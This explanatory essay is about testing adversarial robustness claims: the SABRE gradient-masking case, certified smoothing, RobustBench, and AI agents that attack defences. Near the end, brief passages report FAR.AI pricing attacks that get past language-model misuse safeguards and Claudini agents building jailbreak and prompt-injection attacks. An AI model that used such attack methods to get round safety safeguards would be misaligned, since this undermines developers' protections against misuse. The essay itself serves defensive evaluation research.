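In one case, the fault was a single line of the evaluation code. SABRE, a defence by Diallo and Patras, filters each input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference, accepted it in 2024. Its designers claimed that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence.

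SABRE's published results already showed signs of gradient masking, as Carlini pointed out in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024). SABRE appeared to keep about 92.66% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to turn every image grey. On a dataset of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. GPT-4 identified both problems when Carlini gave it the 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the paper, and he then checked its answers.

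The filter was differentiable, but the evaluation code wrapped it in BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in. The attack therefore discarded a useful gradient and used a much worse one. Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line and reran the original evaluation. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, accuracy fell below 5%, and with 100 attack steps instead of 7 it fell to 0%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it also fell to 0%.

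The designers then released three revised versions, and Carlini broke each of them with another small change.

| Version | What spoiled the gradient | Change to the attack | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unnecessary BPDA wrapper | Remove the wrapper | 0% accuracy |
| Second | Rounding whose computed slope had the wrong sign | Add a BPDA wrapper around the rounding | 0%, on a network Carlini trained with the released code |
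| Third | Rounding to eight levels, with a slope of zero | Leave out the rounding while computing the attack | From 90% to 0% |
| Fourth | Unexplained | Step in the opposite direction | From 100% to 4% |

The second version contained an attempt at differentiable rounding. Simplified, its code computes

output = round(x) − c·x

where c is a constant. The slope of round(x) is zero wherever it exists, so the slope of the whole expression is −c. In front of the small classifier, such a stage would reverse the sign of every gradient entry. FGSM would then move (1.0, 0.5) to (1.5, 0.0) and raise the score from 2 to about 4.5, away from the error. A check for zero or missing gradients would not catch this fault.

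On MNIST, SABRE's second version turned every pixel black or white, and the repaired attack succeeded 21% of the time. Earlier researchers had measured a 13% success rate against a defence that used only this black-and-white step, so SABRE's filter appeared to weaken the defence. When Carlini switched to finer rounding, the attack succeeded every time. Reports should include tests like these, with components removed or changed.

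In their response to an advance copy of the critique, the designers accepted the grey-image argument in theory but said that no particular attack is guaranteed to find such images. They are right, but in saying so they concede that their figure measures the attack's failure rather than the system's robustness. They also said that gradient-free attacks lay outside their threat model. Carlini replied that anyone who can compute a gradient can ignore it and use only the loss.

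It remains unclear which system produced the published results. According to Carlini, the designers first said the rounding was a necessary part of the original defence, and later said the version without rounding matched the original experiments. He sent them the adversarial examples for the fourth version, but they did not confirm that these worked. His main finding doesn't depend on this dispute, because the designers acknowledged that the one-line change reduced the original code's accuracy to 0%.

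### Whether a slower attack counts as a defence

Some defences leave adversarial examples in place but increase the computation needed to find them. Athalye and colleagues do not count this as robustness. Carlini and colleagues add that few realistic attackers could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

Real attackers have limited time and money, so FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reports what it costs to get past the safeguards of leading language models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that two of four models broke for under $300 each, while the other two withstood FAR.AI's attempts. Attacking safeguards against misuse differs from making small changes to an image, but in both cases a price helps a developer judge whether an attack would be worthwhile for the attacker.

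Whether an attack is worth its price depends on what the attacker gains and how often they have to pay. An attack that costs $300 per image loses money if each success earns $10. But if $300 buys one perturbation that works on 1,000 images, each success costs 30 cents. Defenders may also bear the slowdown, since a purifier that runs 100 denoising steps slows every ordinary prediction as well as every attack step.

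Gradient masking is a particularly unreliable way to make attacks take more effort, because the measured effort is only what the best attack so far requires. Standard attacks on SABRE seemed hopeless, however much effort went into them, until someone deleted a wrapper. It is easier to justify claiming that a server-enforced query limit makes attacks harder, provided the attacker can't get the weights or a good substitute model.

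Carlini and colleagues list three reasons for testing robustness: to stop an attacker, to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, and to measure progress towards human abilities. The effort an attack takes matters only for the first. In worst-case testing, the attack is a way to find rare failures. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, so the tester wants an attack that will find one, however long it takes.

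A claim that a defense makes attacks take more effort can be a legitimate security claim, but it is different from a claim of robust accuracy. A report that makes it should state the effort in steps, queries, hours or money, and explain why a better attack would not need far less.

### Proof instead of attack

Certified robustness is established without an attack, so it doesn't depend on attack quality. The share of inputs that are both certified and correctly classified is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

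Randomised smoothing can certify large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier from a base network f as follows:

1. Make many copies of the input and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Run f on every copy.
3. Return the most common class.

If f gives that class with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then no change with an L2 length below

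R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of that distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius R is about 1.16.

The proof assumes the worst base network f that fits the facts. Changing the input by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If f errs on 1% of the original cloud, the shift causes the most errors when that 1% lies at the far edge in the direction of δ, behind a flat boundary 2.33σ from the centre. After a shift of length d, the share of correct answers is therefore still at least Φ(2.33 − d/σ). With σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.5 leaves at least 91% correct, and the share can fall to one half only when d reaches 1.16.

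The proof makes no assumptions about f and doesn't use its gradient, so gradient masking can't inflate the radius. For a linear classifier, the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. The small classifier's input (1.0, 0.5) is 2/√13, or about 0.55, from the boundary. With σ = 0.5, the classifier labels about 87% of the noisy copies correctly, and the formula also gives 0.55.

The guarantee has a price, though. Noise makes images harder to classify, and more noise is usually needed to certify a larger radius. Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet were:

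| L2 radius | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

The radii are small compared with common L∞ budgets. At 8/255, an attacker can move a CIFAR-10 image by up to 1.74 in L2, well beyond the 1.16 in the example. On a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness only to L∞ changes of up to about 0.33/255, or about a third of one step in pixel value.

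Sampling is another cost, because nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network. Suppose the tester wants 99.9% confidence and every one of n noisy copies gets the same class. Then p is at least 0.001^(1/n), which with σ = 0.5 gives these radii:

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Each certificate therefore requires many runs of the network and has a small chance of being wrong. The deployed system must also classify many noisy copies of each input, because the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to f alone.

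Later researchers combined smoothing with adversarial training and tried other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes. The survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes this work and notes negative results on smoothing. Any certificate covers only the inputs someone has certified, and Carlini and colleagues point out that it proves nothing about the next input the system receives.

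### What the best published results rest on

A proof and an attack together can narrow a network's true robust accuracy to a small range. One certified network on RobustBench has a provable accuracy of 32.24% at an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range less than half a point wide. But it classifies only 44.73% of unchanged images correctly.

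The table's leader in April 2026 classified 93.68% of unchanged images correctly and 73.71% under attack, but the second figure is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. Its designers trained a very large network with 300 million extra synthetic images. Of the top ten entries, eight used between 20 and 300 million synthetic images, and the other two added a component to a network trained that way. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 44.04% under attack. The table doesn't include Wu and colleagues' network, whose reported accuracy is slightly higher than the leader's. On CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, the best figure in RobustBench was 42.66%.

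Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the leading CIFAR-10 model, studied how robust accuracy grows with network size, the amount and quality of synthetic data, and compute. All of these helped, but the trends levelled off below 100%. When they showed people the adversarial images that their network misclassified, people got many of them wrong too. Some changes within the budget had evidently altered what the image appeared to show, so it is questionable to count those misclassifications as the network's errors. Perfect robust accuracy is therefore probably not a sensible target for this benchmark.

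RobustBench excludes defences with zero input gradients, randomness or an optimisation loop during inference, because these often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. It also treats AutoAttack results as provisional and lists the best known estimate of robust accuracy beside them. For example, a stronger attack lowered the stable neural ODE's robust accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%. The corrected figures are better for comparing defences, but the reliability of each rank still depends on which attacks people have tried on that entry.

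### Can AI agents do the re-testing?

Few researchers re-test other people's defences. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper that did this for every ten that proposed a defence. AI agents could help close this gap, and a benchmark measures how well they re-test defences.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* by searching about 612,000 papers for image defences with public code. They kept 211 suitably varied ones and tried to run them, but most still did not work after a few hours of effort. The benchmark contains 51 working implementations from 46 papers, as well as 24 defences from an online course, rewritten to be easy to study. An agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return adversarial versions of the images. The agent succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half its original value.

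In the later conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report these success rates:

| Attacker | Teaching exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two single models did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the research defences. Testing only on tidy code would not have revealed that difference. These scores date from July 2025, and current agents can probably do better.

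The earlier version of the study shows where agents failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. It carried out a working FGSM attack on 13 and a working PGD attack on 11. In one failed attempt, it gave a non-differentiable component a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. It never found the right repair when PGD failed because of obfuscated gradients. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, mostly because the models kept calling functions that this version lacks.

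An agent's failure to break a defence was weak evidence of robustness, because agents often failed before they had attacked anything. A success is much more informative because anyone can check the images the agent produced. But Carlini and colleagues caution that some of their implementations of the defences were simplified or poorly tuned, so breaking one does not prove that the original defence fails. Running an agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, which is cheap enough for designers to try one before they publish.

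Agents have since helped to invent attacks as well. In *Claudini* (2026), language-model agents repeatedly modify attack algorithms and keep improving their measured success. The resulting white-box attacks on language models outperformed more than 30 existing methods on tests of jailbreaking and prompt injection. Improving a score is probably easier for an agent than getting abandoned research code to run, but a designer can remove much of the second difficulty by releasing working code and weights.
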